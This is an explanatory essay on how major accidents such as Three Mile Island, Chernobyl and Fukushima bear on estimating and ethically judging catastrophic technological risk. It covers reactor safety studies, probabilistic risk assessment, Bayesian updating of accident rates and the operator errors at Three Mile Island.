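# How major technological accidents shape the ethical assessment of catastrophic risk

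## Technological risk and the major accidents: background

Technological risk is the possibility that a technology in use will harm people, property or the environment. Cars and ladders cause harm through many small accidents, so a few years of records show how dangerous they are. Nuclear reactors, large chemical works and offshore oil platforms are harder to judge because most of them run for years without a serious accident, yet a single failure can kill hundreds of people or force a whole district to evacuate. The main question in the ethical debate about such technologies is how one disaster should change our judgement of a technology that usually works.

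A major accident does not by itself show whether it was wrong to accept the risk. If engineers expected one bad accident in a generation and one occurred, their estimate may have been right. But investigators may find that the estimate left out what went wrong, or that people living nearby never knew what the plant held.

### Risk, expected harm and the reactor-year

In everyday speech, a risk is anything bad that might happen, but engineers want to express risk as a number. The simplest technical meaning in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) is the probability of the unwanted event. Another, now standard in many disciplines, is that probability multiplied by a measure of severity, commonly the number of deaths. The expected harm of a whole technology is the sum of these products for all the harms it could cause.

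Suppose that in any year a chemical plant has a one in ten chance of an accident that kills one worker, and a one in 10,000 chance of an accident that kills 1,000 people in the nearby town. Each contributes 0.1 expected deaths a year (0.1 × 1 and 0.0001 × 1,000), so the plant's expected harm is 0.2 deaths a year. A few decades of records would test the estimate for the small accident, but no plant runs long enough to test the estimate for the large one. If the real chance of the large accident is one in 1,000, the expected harm is 1.1 deaths a year.

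The larger accident in this example is a catastrophe, meaning a single event that does very great harm, whether through deaths, illness or uninhabitable land. There is no agreed minimum number of deaths for a catastrophe.

Nuclear engineers state accident rates per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year. A hundred reactors running for ten years make 1,000 reactor-years. At a rate of one severe accident per 10,000 reactor-years, that fleet would have about a one in ten chance of a severe accident during the decade, although the same rate would look negligible to the owner of one plant.

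Decision theorists distinguish decisions "under risk", where the probabilities are available, from decisions "under uncertainty", where some or all of them are missing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, almost all real decisions are made under uncertainty. Treating a probability as known is therefore a simplification, which is reasonable for a component with a long service record but much less so for an expert's estimate of how often a new type of component will fail.

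### Reactors before 1975: distance and design

In the United States, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which Congress created in 1946, was responsible for judging reactors. A 1954 law required the AEC both to promote a commercial nuclear industry and to protect the public from its hazards. According to *A Short History of Nuclear Regulation, 1946–2009* (Walker and Wellock, 2010), these duties proved incompatible within one agency.

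The AEC's advisers relied at first on distance. A Reactor Safeguards Committee under the physicist Edward Teller proposed a formula for the empty zone around a reactor, which Bartel (2016), in *WASH-1400 The Reactor Safety Study*, reproduces:

radius in miles = 0.01 × √(power in kilowatts)

The B reactor at Hanford, a site that made plutonium for weapons, had a power of 250,000 kilowatts. The square root of that is 500, which gave a radius of five miles. The committee defended this cautious rule on the grounds that nobody yet knew enough to recommend that people live any closer. But even at isolated Hanford, the circles extended beyond the government's land. The committee then asked General Electric, which operated the site, for "foolproof" safety devices, but the company never found any.

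The formula was impractical for commercial power plants. A large station of the late 1960s produced about 1,000 megawatts of electricity from some 3,000 megawatts of heat, for which the formula gave a radius of 17 miles, and utilities wanted to build near their customers. The AEC informally ruled out plants inside cities but became more receptive to suburban sites. To compensate, it relied more on engineered safeguards, such as emergency cooling systems and the containment building, the heavy shell around the reactor.

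The AEC used the design-basis accident, originally called the "maximum credible accident," to decide what those safeguards should withstand. This was an event that engineers judged credible enough that the plant had to survive it, such as a loss of grid power or a major break in the reactor's coolant system. A meteor strike was possible, but engineers did not consider it credible, so designers could ignore it. For design-basis accidents, the AEC required backup equipment and assumed the worst probable conditions.

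This approach gave designers a definite task and required no failure statistics, which hardly existed. Its weakness was in what the list left out. Calling an event incredible means estimating its probability without stating a number, and a plant that survives every listed event may still fail through a combination that nobody listed. The chairman of the AEC's advisory committee told Congress in 1956 that whether a hazard was acceptably low was "a matter of competent judgment".

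Assessing reactor safety in the 1960s required judgement that went far beyond operating experience. Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued permits for 28 reactors of 800 to 1,100 megawatts, while experience came from units of about 200 megawatts or less. In 1967 an AEC task force concluded that a core meltdown could breach the containment building if the emergency cooling failed. Regulators had until then treated containment as the last independent barrier, but safety now depended heavily on the emergency cooling. In tests in Idaho in 1970 and 1971, about 90 per cent of the emergency coolant ran out through the original break without reaching the core. Walker and Wellock caution that the test core was nine inches long, compared with twelve feet in a power reactor, and differed in other ways. The tests were therefore weak evidence of how a real plant would behave, but they cast doubt on the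 calculations that engineers were using to predict such accidents.

### WASH-740 and the missing probability

The AEC had already published an estimate of how bad the worst accident might be. In 1957 Congress was deciding whether the government should insure reactor owners, because private insurers would cover no more than $60 million per reactor. Its Joint Committee on Atomic Energy asked for a study, and Brookhaven National Laboratory carried it out. The AEC published the study as *Theoretical Possibilities and Consequences of Major Accidents in Large Nuclear Power Plants*, better known as WASH-740.

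The analysts estimated the effects of the worst possible accidents at a reactor with 500 megawatts of heat output in a typical location. According to the American Nuclear Society's *The origins of The Reactor Safety Study*, they found that a sudden loss of coolant, followed by the failure of both the emergency cooling and the containment, could kill 3,400 people and cause $7 billion of property damage. That year Congress approved $560 million of public and private insurance combined, about a twelfth of the property damage alone.

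The AEC's best evidence for the probability was a poll of experts, whose answers put it in the range of one in a million per reactor-year. The AEC conceded that nobody knew the exact figure or ever would. Bartel adds that some experts refused to give a number because any number would encourage the belief that one could be found.

The estimated risk depended heavily on that poll. If the worst accident kills 3,400 people and has a one-in-a-million chance of happening per reactor-year, it adds 0.0034 expected deaths per reactor-year, or about one death in 300 years of operation. If the experts were too optimistic by a factor of 1,000, it adds 3.4 expected deaths per reactor-year, and few people would want the plant. WASH-740 gave readers no way to tell which figure was closer to the truth.

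In 1953 General Electric's head of statistics at Hanford proposed estimating the probability of a disaster by treating it as a chain of small malfunctions and mistakes, then combining the chances of each. Within eight months the company realized that it could not get realistic answers. Its staff had trouble imagining all the ways a disaster could happen, and neither its statisticians nor its engineers understood both the reactors and the statistics.

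The AEC met the same difficulty when it updated WASH-740 in 1964 and 1965. Reactors had grown, so the estimated consequences of an accident were worse, and the AEC hired a contractor to put them in proportion by estimating how likely such an accident was. The contractor's estimates for a catastrophic accident ranged from one in 100 million a year down to one in 10 quadrillion. The lowest estimate implies that a reactor would run, on average, for about 700,000 times the age of the universe before having a major accident.

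The AEC attributed much of the error to common-cause failures, in which one event disables several safeguards that the calculation treats as independent. Three valves that each fail once in 1,000 demands will all fail together once in a billion demands if their failures are independent. But a fire in the room that houses them could disable all three at once, making the calculation invalid. The AEC did not publish the update. When Senator Mike Gravel asked for it in 1970, the AEC withheld it and promised a new study. That study became WASH-1400 (1975), the first full attempt to calculate the probabilities of reactor accidents.

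### Chauncey Starr and the risks people accept

Even with a sound probability estimate, the AEC would not have known how much risk the public ought to bear. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr proposed using accident statistics to find an answer. He assumed that society reaches an acceptable balance between a technology's benefits and the deaths it causes through trial, error and correction. If so, the death rates that persist show what people are prepared to accept.

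In his best-known result, Starr suggested that the public would accept voluntary risks roughly 1,000 times as great as involuntary ones. He also suggested that acceptable risk rises with about the third power of the benefit, so an activity twice as beneficial could be eight times as dangerous and still be acceptable. People, he proposed, use the death rate from disease as a yardstick for other risks.

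Starr's numbers proved unreliable when Otway and Cohen (1975) reanalysed his data in *Revealed Preferences*. They fitted curves to the data and found that voluntary risk rose with benefit to the power of 1.8, and involuntary risk with benefit to about the sixth power. The two curves crossed, so no single ratio could describe the gap between them. Starr's involuntary curve rested on four points (motor vehicles, commercial aviation, electric power and natural hazards), and he had placed the last one arbitrarily because natural hazards bring no benefit. For electricity he assumed a benefit of about $1,000 per person, but a different, reasonable method gave about $100.

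Otway and Cohen still thought that personal control, and the chance to avoid a risk altogether, play an important part in what people accept. That part of Starr's finding is plausible even without the factor of 1,000. A deeper problem is that people who live with an involuntary risk may not have accepted it at all. They may have had no power to refuse it, and a death rate does not show whether they consented.

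### Eight accidents

The accidents below happened after WASH-740 and Starr's paper, and they come up repeatedly in later debate. The last column shows how many people died immediately or within a few months. It excludes later deaths from illness and evacuation, whose number is disputed for several of these accidents.

| Accident | What failed | Immediate deaths |
|---|---|---|
| Flixborough, England, 1974 | A temporary pipe at a chemical works gave way, and a cloud of cyclohexane exploded | 28 |
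| Seveso, Italy, 1976 | A runaway reaction at a chemical plant released dioxin over nearby towns | None |
| Three Mile Island, United States, 1979 | A relief valve stuck open, operators misread the signs, and the reactor core partly melted | None |
| Bhopal, India, 1984 | Water entered a tank at a pesticide plant, and toxic methyl isocyanate gas escaped over the city | More than 2,000; counts vary widely |
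| Challenger, United States, 1986 | A rubber seal in one of the space shuttle's booster rockets failed in cold weather | 7 |
| Chernobyl, Soviet Union, 1986 | Power surged during a test at a reactor of unstable design, which exploded and burned | About 30 |
| Piper Alpha, North Sea, 1988 | Workers on an oil platform started a pump whose safety valve was out for maintenance, and leaking gas exploded | 167 |
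| Fukushima, Japan, 2011 | A tsunami knocked out the power for cooling, and three reactor cores melted | None from radiation; the tsunami drowned two workers at the plant |

The accident that came closest to WASH-740's figure of 3,400 deaths happened at a pesticide plant. None of the three reactor accidents killed nearly that many people at once. The number of immediate deaths also does not predict an accident's influence. Bartel calls Three Mile Island a major turning point for the nuclear industry, in the United States and abroad, although it gave the public no significant dose of radiation.

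The victims also differed in their involvement with the technology. The crews of Challenger and Piper Alpha died at work, while most of the dead at Bhopal were residents who had no part in running the plant. Shrader-Frechette (1998), in *Risk*, observes that societal risks, such as those from liquefied gas facilities, tend to be imposed on people, while individual risks, such as those of a fatty diet, are more a matter of choice. She expects the imposed risks to cause more ethical controversy.

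### Three ways to judge an imposed risk

One way to judge an imposed risk is to add up the expected harms and benefits of each option and choose the option with the best total. Every death counts equally, and the result can be no more reliable than the probabilities used.

Another approach is to ask whether the people exposed to a risk have consented to it and whether they get a fair share of the benefits. In 1956 the US Atomic Energy Commission allowed an experimental type of reactor to be built within 30 miles of Detroit and Toledo, although its own advisers doubted that there was enough information to assure the public's safety. Walker and Wellock report that it also refused to show the advisers' report to the governor of Michigan. On this view, the secrecy was wrong even if the reactor never hurt anyone. But consent cannot mean that each person has a veto, because driving puts others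 at risk and a single resident could then forbid everyone else to drive.

People can also choose the option whose worst result is least bad, however unlikely that result is. This rule is appealing when the only available probability comes from a poll of experts. But every technology could conceivably cause some disaster, so anyone applying the rule must still decide which disasters are too far-fetched to count, as the reactor designers did with the meteor.

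## How an accident changes the estimated probability of the next one

Engineers can estimate how often a reactor will melt down in two ways. They can calculate it from the ways the plant's parts might fail together, or they can count past accidents and divide by years of operation. There were almost no accidents to count in the first two decades of nuclear power, so the calculation came first. Each accident since then has let people check the calculation, and they disagree about how inaccurate it has been.

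### From a broken pipe to a core melt

Probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) combines the failure rates of parts with the rates of human error to estimate how often a whole system will have an accident. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC)'s *Reactor Safety Study* (1975), also known as WASH-1400, applied this method to American nuclear power plants, using two plants as models for the rest. Norman Rasmussen, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, directed the study.

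The analysts began with an initiating event, such as a break in a large cooling pipe, and listed the systems that would affect what happened next. In their simplified example, these were the electricity supply, the emergency core cooling, the equipment that removes radioactivity from the air inside the building, and the containment. An event tree is a diagram that branches according to whether each system works or fails, showing every path from the broken pipe to a final outcome. Four systems with two outcomes each make 16 paths, but none of the other three systems can work without electricity, so about half the paths are impossible and can be removed.

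Each branch needs a probability. Complete safety systems had failed too rarely to provide statistics, so Rasmussen's team used fault trees, which work backwards from a failure to its possible causes. Suppose the safety systems need both alternating current for power and direct current for the controls, and the probability of losing each is 0.001. Losing either one disables the systems, so the analyst adds the two probabilities to get 0.002. But the plant loses alternating current only if the outside grid and its own diesel generators both fail, so the analyst multiplies those probabilities. If the grid has a 0.1 probability of failing and the generators have a 0.01 probability, the probability that both fail is 0.001. The analyst continues down the tree to pumps, valves and switches with known failure rates. The team took most of these rates from other industries, including coal-fired and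 oil-fired power stations and chemical plants.

The frequency of an accident is the product of the numbers along its path in the event tree. If the pipe breaks once in 10,000 reactor-years and the electricity then fails with probability 0.002, both happen once in 5 million reactor-years. Rasmussen's team added up the frequencies of the paths that led to a core melt and got about one in 20,000 reactor-years. For the 100 reactors that the United States expected to have by 1980, this meant a one in 200 chance of a core melt each year.

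To estimate the harm, the team considered 140,000 combinations of radioactive release, weather and population pattern. The most likely core melt would kill nobody, while the worst would kill 3,300 people within about a year, close to the 3,400 deaths in WASH-740. Unlike the older figure, the new one came with a calculated probability of about one in a billion per reactor-year. In the executive summary, the team put the chance that 100 reactors would cause an accident with 1,000 or more deaths at one in a million a year, the same as the chance of a meteorite doing so.

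### Failures that share a cause

The common-cause failures that spoiled the AEC's estimates in 1965 can also distort a PRA. Raju (2014), in *Estimating the frequency of nuclear accidents*, illustrates the problem with the 13 backup diesel generators at Fukushima. Suppose that each has a one in ten chance of failing in a given year. If the failures are independent, the chance that exactly 12 fail is:

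13 × 0.1¹² × 0.9 ≈ 1.2 × 10⁻¹¹

The calculated probability that 12 of the 13 generators fail is roughly one in 100 billion. The calculation multiplies by 13 because any one of the generators could be the one that kept working. In March 2011 a single tsunami disabled 12 of them.

Suppose that a wave high enough to flood the generators arrives once in 1,000 years. The chance of losing them is then at least one in 1,000 a year, about 100 million times higher than in the first calculation. Adding a fourteenth generator would cut the chance in that calculation to a tenth, but the wave would flood it too if it stood in the same place as the others.

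Raju's calculation is deliberately naive, and analysts use more careful methods. Rasmussen's team warned that assuming failures were independent could lead to serious errors, and put much of its effort into looking for shared causes, such as a manufacturing defect or an operator's mistake that affected several systems. Later analysts also included outside hazards. Westinghouse, the American manufacturer of the AP1000 reactor, considered floods, earthquakes and extreme winds, and concluded that they added little to the risk.

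Estimates of how often extreme floods and earthquakes occur are still poor, and nobody can prove that a list of shared causes is complete. Raju adds that once engineers have fixed the obvious weaknesses, most of the remaining risk comes from unlikely combinations of events. Analysts are most likely to miss these combinations, so the estimate is harder to trust for a very safe plant than for a mediocre one.

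Before the 787 entered service, Boeing estimated that the plane's lithium-ion batteries would vent smoke once in 10 million flight hours, but it happened twice in 52,000 hours.

### The Lewis review and Three Mile Island

Critics attacked WASH-1400 as soon as it appeared. In 1977 Representative Morris Udall told the NRC that many people thought the study gave a misleading impression of certainty, and asked for an independent group to write a new summary. The NRC instead appointed seven experts, under the physicist Harold Lewis, to review the whole study.

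Lewis, Budnitz and colleagues (1978) concluded in *Risk Assessment Review Group Report to the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission* that the error bounds were "greatly understated". They could not tell whether the estimated probability of a core melt was too high or too low. Rasmussen's team had raised the estimate by leaving out operators' ability to improvise during an accident, but had lowered it by dealing poorly with common-cause failures and perhaps by missing some accidents altogether.

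In the summary, Rasmussen's team claimed that its accident probabilities were accurate to within a factor of five, although the failure rates used to calculate them were generally uncertain by a factor of 10 or 100. The narrower range is plausible if the errors in those rates mostly cancel out, but they would accumulate if the same experts were too optimistic about every valve and pump.

The reviewers nevertheless thought the method was sound and recommended that the NRC use it more widely. One of them, Frank von Hippel, disagreed in a footnote, doubting that anyone could use it to show with high confidence that the probability of a core melt was well below the limit set by experience. His objection matters most for the lowest estimates, such as one accident in a million reactor-years, because people would have to trust the calculation far beyond what any record can confirm.

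In January 1979 the NRC withdrew its endorsement of the executive summary and warned against uncritical use of the risk figures.

Two months later, the accident at Three Mile Island revived support for PRA. Regulators had concentrated on large pipe breaks, but Rasmussen's team had identified small leaks and operator error as important contributors to the risk, and the accident involved both. Six months before the accident, Lewis and colleagues had complained that the NRC's research and regulation did not adequately reflect the team's finding. The commissions that investigated the accident called for more risk assessment, according to *The Reactor Safety Study*, a short history by the NRC's historian, Thomas Wellock. By 1982 the NRC's chairman considered it important for licensing, new designs and inspections. Wellock argues that the method became more useful once nobody needed it to prove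 that reactors were the safest of all technologies.

Three Mile Island showed that the team had identified the right kinds of accident, but it was weak evidence about how often they happen. If a core melt occurs on average once every 20,000 reactor-years, the chance of one within the first 500 is about 2.5 per cent. An accident that early was therefore surprising, but it could not refute the estimate.

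Robert Budnitz, who served on the Lewis committee and later directed the NRC's research office, has also defended the numbers. Bartel quotes his judgement, about 40 years later, that the team missed no important accident sequences and that its frequencies were "more or less right". The claim about the sequences has good support. For example, the team identified the complete loss of alternating current as an important danger more than a decade before the NRC issued a rule on it in 1988. But Budnitz's claim about the frequencies is an expert's opinion, and the only independent check on them is to count accidents.

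### Combining the calculation with the record

Raju counts eight accidents that damaged the cores of commercial reactors before the end of 2012. Two were at Saint-Laurent in France, in 1969 and 1980. The others were at Three Mile Island, Chernobyl, Greifswald in East Germany (1989) and three reactors at Fukushima. By the end of 2012 the world's reactors had run for 15,247 reactor-years, so there was one accident per 1,906 reactor-years. This is about ten times the rate estimated in WASH-1400.

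Eight accidents are not many, so the estimate should also draw on what engineers know about reactors. Bayes' theorem is one way to combine the two kinds of evidence. The analyst starts with a prior, an estimate made before looking at the accident record, and revises it according to how well each possible accident rate explains that record.

For rare accidents at a constant rate, the arithmetic is short. The analyst writes the prior as if it were experience: *a* accidents in *b* reactor-years. (In technical terms, this is a gamma distribution with mean *a*/*b*.) After *n* real accidents in *T* reactor-years, the new average rate is:

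(*a* + *n*) / (*b* + *T*)

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque (2012), in *How did Fukushima-Daiichi core meltdown change the probability of nuclear accidents?*, use this formula with a prior of one accident in 3,500 reactor-years, which is close to the upper bound in WASH-1400, and with a prior of one in 10,000, which is close to the average in a 1990 NRC study of five plants. The table below applies the formula to Raju's eight accidents and adds a prior of one in 2 million, which is close to Westinghouse's estimate for the AP1000. In each case *a* is 1.

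| Prior | New rate | Weight of the record | Chance of eight or more accidents, given the prior |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 3,500 | 9 / 18,747, or 1 in 2,083 | 81% | 19% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 9 / 25,247, or 1 in 2,805 | 60% | 1.8% |
| 1 in 2 million | 9 / 2,015,247, or 1 in 224,000 | 0.8% | About 1 in 10¹⁷ |

The new rate is a weighted average of the prior rate and the observed rate. The observed rate has weight *T* / (*b* + *T*), where *T* is the number of real reactor-years and *b* is the number of imaginary reactor-years the prior represents. For a prior of one accident in 2 million reactor-years, *b* is 2 million, about 130 times as many reactor-years as all real reactors had run. The eight accidents raise this estimate ninefold, but it is still less than a hundredth of the observed rate.

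The reason is the confidence built into the prior, more than the low rate. An engineer whose best estimate is also one in 2 million, but who is much less sure of it, could write the prior as 0.01 accidents in 20,000 reactor-years. The updated estimate is then 8.01 / 35,247, or one in 4,400, which is fairly close to the recorded rate. Anyone who quotes a very low accident rate should say how sure they are of it, because that determines how much an accident would change their estimate.

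The last column of the table suggests another response. Someone whose prior gives the actual record a one in 10¹⁷ chance should conclude that the prior is wrong and look for the mistake in the calculation that produced it, rather than adjust the result.

These updates are only an illustration, since the older priors already reflect some of the same experience. Five of the eight accidents happened before the 1990 study, and its analysts knew about Three Mile Island and Chernobyl. A fairer test of their estimate uses only the period after the Greifswald accident, when three reactors were damaged in roughly 10,200 reactor-years. That record raises the prior of one in 10,000 to about one in 5,000.

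The formula also shows how much a single accident should change the estimate. When *a* is 1, the first accident doubles the estimated rate, while the tenth raises it by only 10 per cent. An industry that has had no serious accident should therefore be careful about boasting of its record, because one accident could sharply raise its estimated rate.

In 2011 India's prime minister called the safety record of the country's reactors "impeccable". Raju points out that India had only 394 reactor-years of experience even by the time of his study. If the true accident rate were one per 1,000 reactor-years, India would still have had a 67 per cent chance of having no accident in that time. Rasmussen's team made a similar mistake in 1975 when it called 200 reactor-years without a core melt "significant".

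### How much Fukushima changed the estimate

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque asked how much the Fukushima accident should raise the estimated risk. They compared several statistical models using a list of ten core melts between 1959 and 2011, which counted the three at Fukushima as one.

| Model | Rate before Fukushima | Rate after Fukushima | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate, from the record alone | 1 in 1,620 | 1 in 1,500 | 8% |
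| Constant rate, with a prior of 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 2,460 | 1 in 2,280 | 8% |
| Rate that changes steadily over time | 1 in 103,000 | 1 in 31,000 | More than threefold |
| Recent years count most | 1 in 22,600 | 1 in 510 | 44-fold |

In the constant-rate model, Fukushima raises the estimated accident rate by increasing the number of accidents from nine to ten, though the extra year of operation slightly offsets this. The model treats a reactor from 1960 as being as good evidence about today's risk as one from 2010. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque find that unconvincing, because designs and operating practices have improved.

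In a model where the accident rate changes steadily over time, the estimated rate halves about every six years. The result is much closer to the industry's calculations, which put the rate for American plants at about one in 50,000 in 2008. But the accidents used for the estimate include experimental reactors that melted in 1959, 1961 and 1966. Including them makes the early years look worse and the later improvement look larger than they would for commercial plants alone.

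The model weighted towards recent years multiplies the weight of earlier experience by 0.814 each year, so an accident from ten years ago counts for about an eighth as much as a new one. Its estimate of the accident rate falls during the quiet years before 2011 and then jumps back to roughly its 1980 level. In their abstract, Escobar Rangel and Lévêque describe the jump as a tenfold increase, but the rates they report differ by a factor of 44.

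A rate of one in 510 would mean a core melt about every 14 months worldwide, assuming 433 reactors. The estimate applies only to the year after the accident, and Fukushima's effect on it would soon fade if no other accident occurred. The model captures the idea that a new accident reveals weaknesses in other plants, but its estimate changes too quickly to help a government decide about a reactor that will run for decades.

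The estimate also depends on which events are counted. Rose and Sweeting (2016) estimated one core melt in 3,704 reactor-years from the historical record, about half the rate that Raju observed. Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette (2016) studied the costs of a wider range of nuclear accidents. They found that costly events became much less frequent after Chernobyl, but a few very large ones accounted for most of the losses. A wider definition gives statisticians more data, but minor accidents may be of little use in predicting the next major one.

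Whether Fukushima counts as one accident or three depends on the question. Raju counts three because each reactor contributed its own years to the total operating experience. This is the right count for estimating how often a reactor melts down. But one tsunami caused all three meltdowns, so they provide much less evidence than three separate accidents would. If Fukushima counts once, the observed rate falls from one in 1,906 reactor-years to one in 2,541.

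People can also misread these rates by mistaking an expected number of accidents for a probability. In 2011 Benjamin Dessus and Bernard Laponche argued in a French newspaper that a major nuclear accident in Europe was a certainty. They divided four reactor explosions by 14,000 reactor-years, then multiplied by 143 reactors and 30 years to get 1.2. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque object that a probability cannot exceed one. The 1.2 is the expected number of accidents, and the corresponding chance of at least one is about 70 per cent. That is still alarming if all 143 reactors share the historical rate.

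### Can the lowest estimates be right?

Raju asks whether the very low accident rates claimed by manufacturers could be correct. The French company Areva, for example, estimated that core damage would occur in its EPR reactor about once in 1.4 million reactor-years. Raju does not try to find the true rate, because he thinks there are too few accidents to estimate it from.

Raju starts by treating all accident rates as equally plausible. Given the eight accidents, he calculates a probability of about 5 in 10²⁴ that the true rate is as low as Areva's figure. He then repeats the test assuming that reactors have become steadily safer since the industry began, by up to a factor of 50. The probability rises to about 3 in 10¹⁶, which is still negligible. Raju warns against reading these numbers as precise, but he believes they decisively refute the manufacturers' claims.

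Raju's test is convincing against anyone who claims such low rates for the reactors that produced the record. It is weaker against the manufacturers, who were describing new designs, the EPR and the AP1000, that had not started operating by the end of 2012. Areva's estimate implies that the EPR is about 700 times safer than the historical average, and Westinghouse's implies that the AP1000 is about 1,000 times safer. Raju limits the improvement to a factor of 50, which assumes much of what the two sides disagree about. But the manufacturers' only evidence for such a large improvement is their own calculations.

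Raju also argues that the industry does not believe its own figures. Indian officials put the chance of core damage at the Kudankulam plant at one in 10 million per reactor-year. Indian law caps compensation at about 25 billion rupees, so at that rate, insuring a reactor for the full amount should cost roughly 2,500 rupees a year. Yet foreign suppliers refused to accept even limited liability.

Their refusal may mean that they distrust the estimate, but there are other explanations. Raju himself notes that a future government might ignore the legal limit after a disaster, and damage at Fukushima may have been as high as $200 billion. A company could reasonably refuse a very small chance of bankruptcy even if it trusted the estimate.

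### Which accidents belong in the record

Defenders of nuclear power often say that past accidents reveal little about modern plants, because the designs were old and the industry has learned from its mistakes. Rasmussen's Reactor Safety Study made an early version of this argument. Its executive summary told readers not to multiply the study's accident rate by the 1,000 reactors that might exist in 2000, because cars and aircraft had become safer with experience and reactors probably would too.

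The philosopher Kristin Shrader-Frechette and the sociologist John Downer are suspicious of this reasoning. They argue that experts explain accidents away to protect their estimates, which Downer calls "disowning" an accident. Experts may blame an obsolete design or a careless operator and conclude that the accident has no bearing on other reactors. If they do this every time, no accident can count as evidence against their estimates.

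Raju gives the example of the World Nuclear Association, an industry body. In January 2011 it declared that no Western-designed reactor could cause a major radiological disaster, even after a severe core melt and a breach of containment. This let it set Chernobyl aside when judging the risk from Western reactors. Two months later, reactors of a Western design melted down at Fukushima. The association first defended its statement, then conceded that it "did not apply to all" Western designs.

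One can test the industry's argument by removing the least relevant accidents from Raju's list. WASH-1400 covered only water-cooled reactors of the American type. Leaving out the accidents at Chernobyl and the two gas-cooled French reactors reduces the eight accidents to five. Even if the total operating experience stays at 15,247 reactor-years, the rate is one accident in about 3,050 reactor-years, more than six times the rate in WASH-1400.

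Excluding Greifswald, a Soviet-designed plant, and counting Fukushima as one accident would lower the rate further, to one in about 7,600, which is within the factor of five that Rasmussen's team allowed. Each of these choices can be defended, but together they reduce the estimated risk by three-quarters. They also favour the industry unfairly, because they remove accidents but keep the safe years of the same types of reactor. Anyone who excludes Chernobyl, for example, should also exclude the years in which similar Soviet reactors ran safely.

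The claim that reactors have become safer has better support. In Raju's data, the first 5,061 reactor-years produced five core-damage accidents, or about one per 1,000. The next 10,200 or so produced only Fukushima, which damaged three reactors. That is one per 3,400 reactor-years if each reactor is counted separately, or one per 10,200 if Fukushima is counted as a single event. Safety therefore seems to have improved by a factor of three to ten. This comparison slightly overstates the improvement because the later period starts just after an accident. It supports the industry's claim of progress, but not an improvement of several hundredfold.

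More data will show only slowly whether reactors have become safer. A fleet of 433 reactors accumulates 4,330 reactor-years in a decade. If core-damage accidents continued at Raju's average rate of one per 1,906 reactor-years, there would still be about a 10 per cent chance of a decade without one, so such a decade would be only modest evidence of improvement.

Escobar Rangel and Lévêque reject some people's description of Fukushima as a "black swan", an event so far outside experience that nobody could reasonably have expected it. Waves higher than ten metres had struck the area before. This was not known when the plant was built in 1966, but the evidence emerged in the 1980s, and neither the operator nor the regulator acted on it. If the accident had been a black swan, we might learn little from it about the quality of risk assessment elsewhere.

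How much an accident should change the estimate for other reactors depends on why it happened, as well as on how many accidents there have been. If the only problem at Fukushima was a low sea wall, the accident should mainly change estimates for reactors on exposed coasts, and a higher wall would fix the problem. But if operators and regulators often ignore new evidence about hazards, inland plants may also be less safe than their assessments suggest. A fault tree built from the failure rates of pumps and valves would not include that possibility. Escobar Rangel and Lévêque think other countries probably have similar problems, though they do not present a survey of plants to show it.

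## What accident inquiries found about causes and blame

The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island, led by the mathematician John Kemeny, agreed in *The Need for Change* (1979) that the operators had turned a minor fault into a serious accident, but did not think their errors were a sufficient explanation. Its twelve members wanted to know why trained people had misread the plant for more than two hours. Several other investigations blamed the accident on operator error, which implied that other plants needed little more than better operators.

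### What the operators could see

The reactor had two separate loops of water. In the primary loop, water passed through the core at about 600°F (315°C), under enough pressure to stop it boiling. It then heated the water in the secondary loop, producing steam that drove the turbine. A tall tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, controlled the pressure in the primary loop. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high.

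The historian J. Samuel Walker (2004), in *Three Mile Island*, gives this sequence for 28 March 1979:

| Time | What happened | What the operators could see |
|---|---|---|
| 4:00 a.m. | Pumps in the secondary loop stopped and the turbine shut down. Backup pumps started, but two closed valves blocked their water | A loud horn and, within seconds, more than 100 flashing lights |
| 8 seconds later | The relief valve had opened, and the control rods stopped the chain reaction | Alarms for the turbine and the reactor |
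| 13 seconds | The relief valve should have closed, but it stuck open | The valve's signal light was off |
| 2 minutes | Emergency pumps began adding about 1,000 gallons of water a minute | Low pressure, but a rising water level in the pressurizer |
| 4½ minutes | The operators shut off one emergency pump and cut back the other | A pressurizer that seemed nearly full |
| 5:14 to 5:41 a.m. | They turned off the four large pumps that drove water through the core | Pumps shaking so hard that the control room vibrated |
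| 6:22 a.m. | A supervisor who had just arrived had a backup valve closed, which ended the leak | Pressure and temperature readings that made him suspect the relief valve |
| About 6:30 a.m. | Fuel rods were breaking open | Radiation alarms |

According to the NRC's short account, instruments indicated that the relief valve was closed. But the signal light showed only whether current was flowing to open the valve, so it went out when the current stopped, whatever the valve's position. A gauge on the tank that collected the escaping water could have revealed the leak, but it was behind the seven-foot instrument panels. The closed valves on the backup water supply went unnoticed for eight minutes. According to Piccard (2011), in *Book Review*, a repair tag hung over one of the two lights that might have shown they were closed.

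No instrument showed how much water was in the core. The operators judged it from the level in the pressurizer, which was rising because water was flowing through the tank and out of the open valve. Their employer and the reactor's manufacturer, Babcock and Wilcox, had both taught them never to let the pressurizer fill completely, because without a cushion of steam in it they could lose control of the pressure. So they cut back the emergency cooling when the core most needed it.

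The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Accidents* puts the water loss at that stage at more than 750 gallons a minute, after allowing for the little water still going in. That rate cannot have lasted, because Walker puts the whole leak at 32,000 gallons over 2 hours and 20 minutes, or about 230 gallons a minute. Those 32,000 gallons were more than a third of the water in the loop. The radioactive material in the fuel kept producing heat after the chain reaction stopped, and about half the core melted.

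The case for blaming the operators at Three Mile Island is that they could have prevented the damage during the first 100 minutes by closing the valve, leaving the emergency pumps alone or keeping the large pumps running. But they were experienced, several had served on the navy's nuclear submarines, and the plant's operators scored above the national average in licensing exams. Their courses, however, dealt mainly with routine tasks and minor faults. Kemeny recalled in MIT Technology Review that one manufacturer's head of training was proud of having banned engineers from teaching operators, because engineers could not make themselves understood.

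### The warning from Davis-Besse

The same sequence had already happened at another Babcock and Wilcox reactor. On 24 September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio, and the operators turned off the emergency pumps. After 22 minutes one of them realized what was wrong and closed the backup valve. The reactor was running at only 9 per cent of full power, and nothing was damaged.

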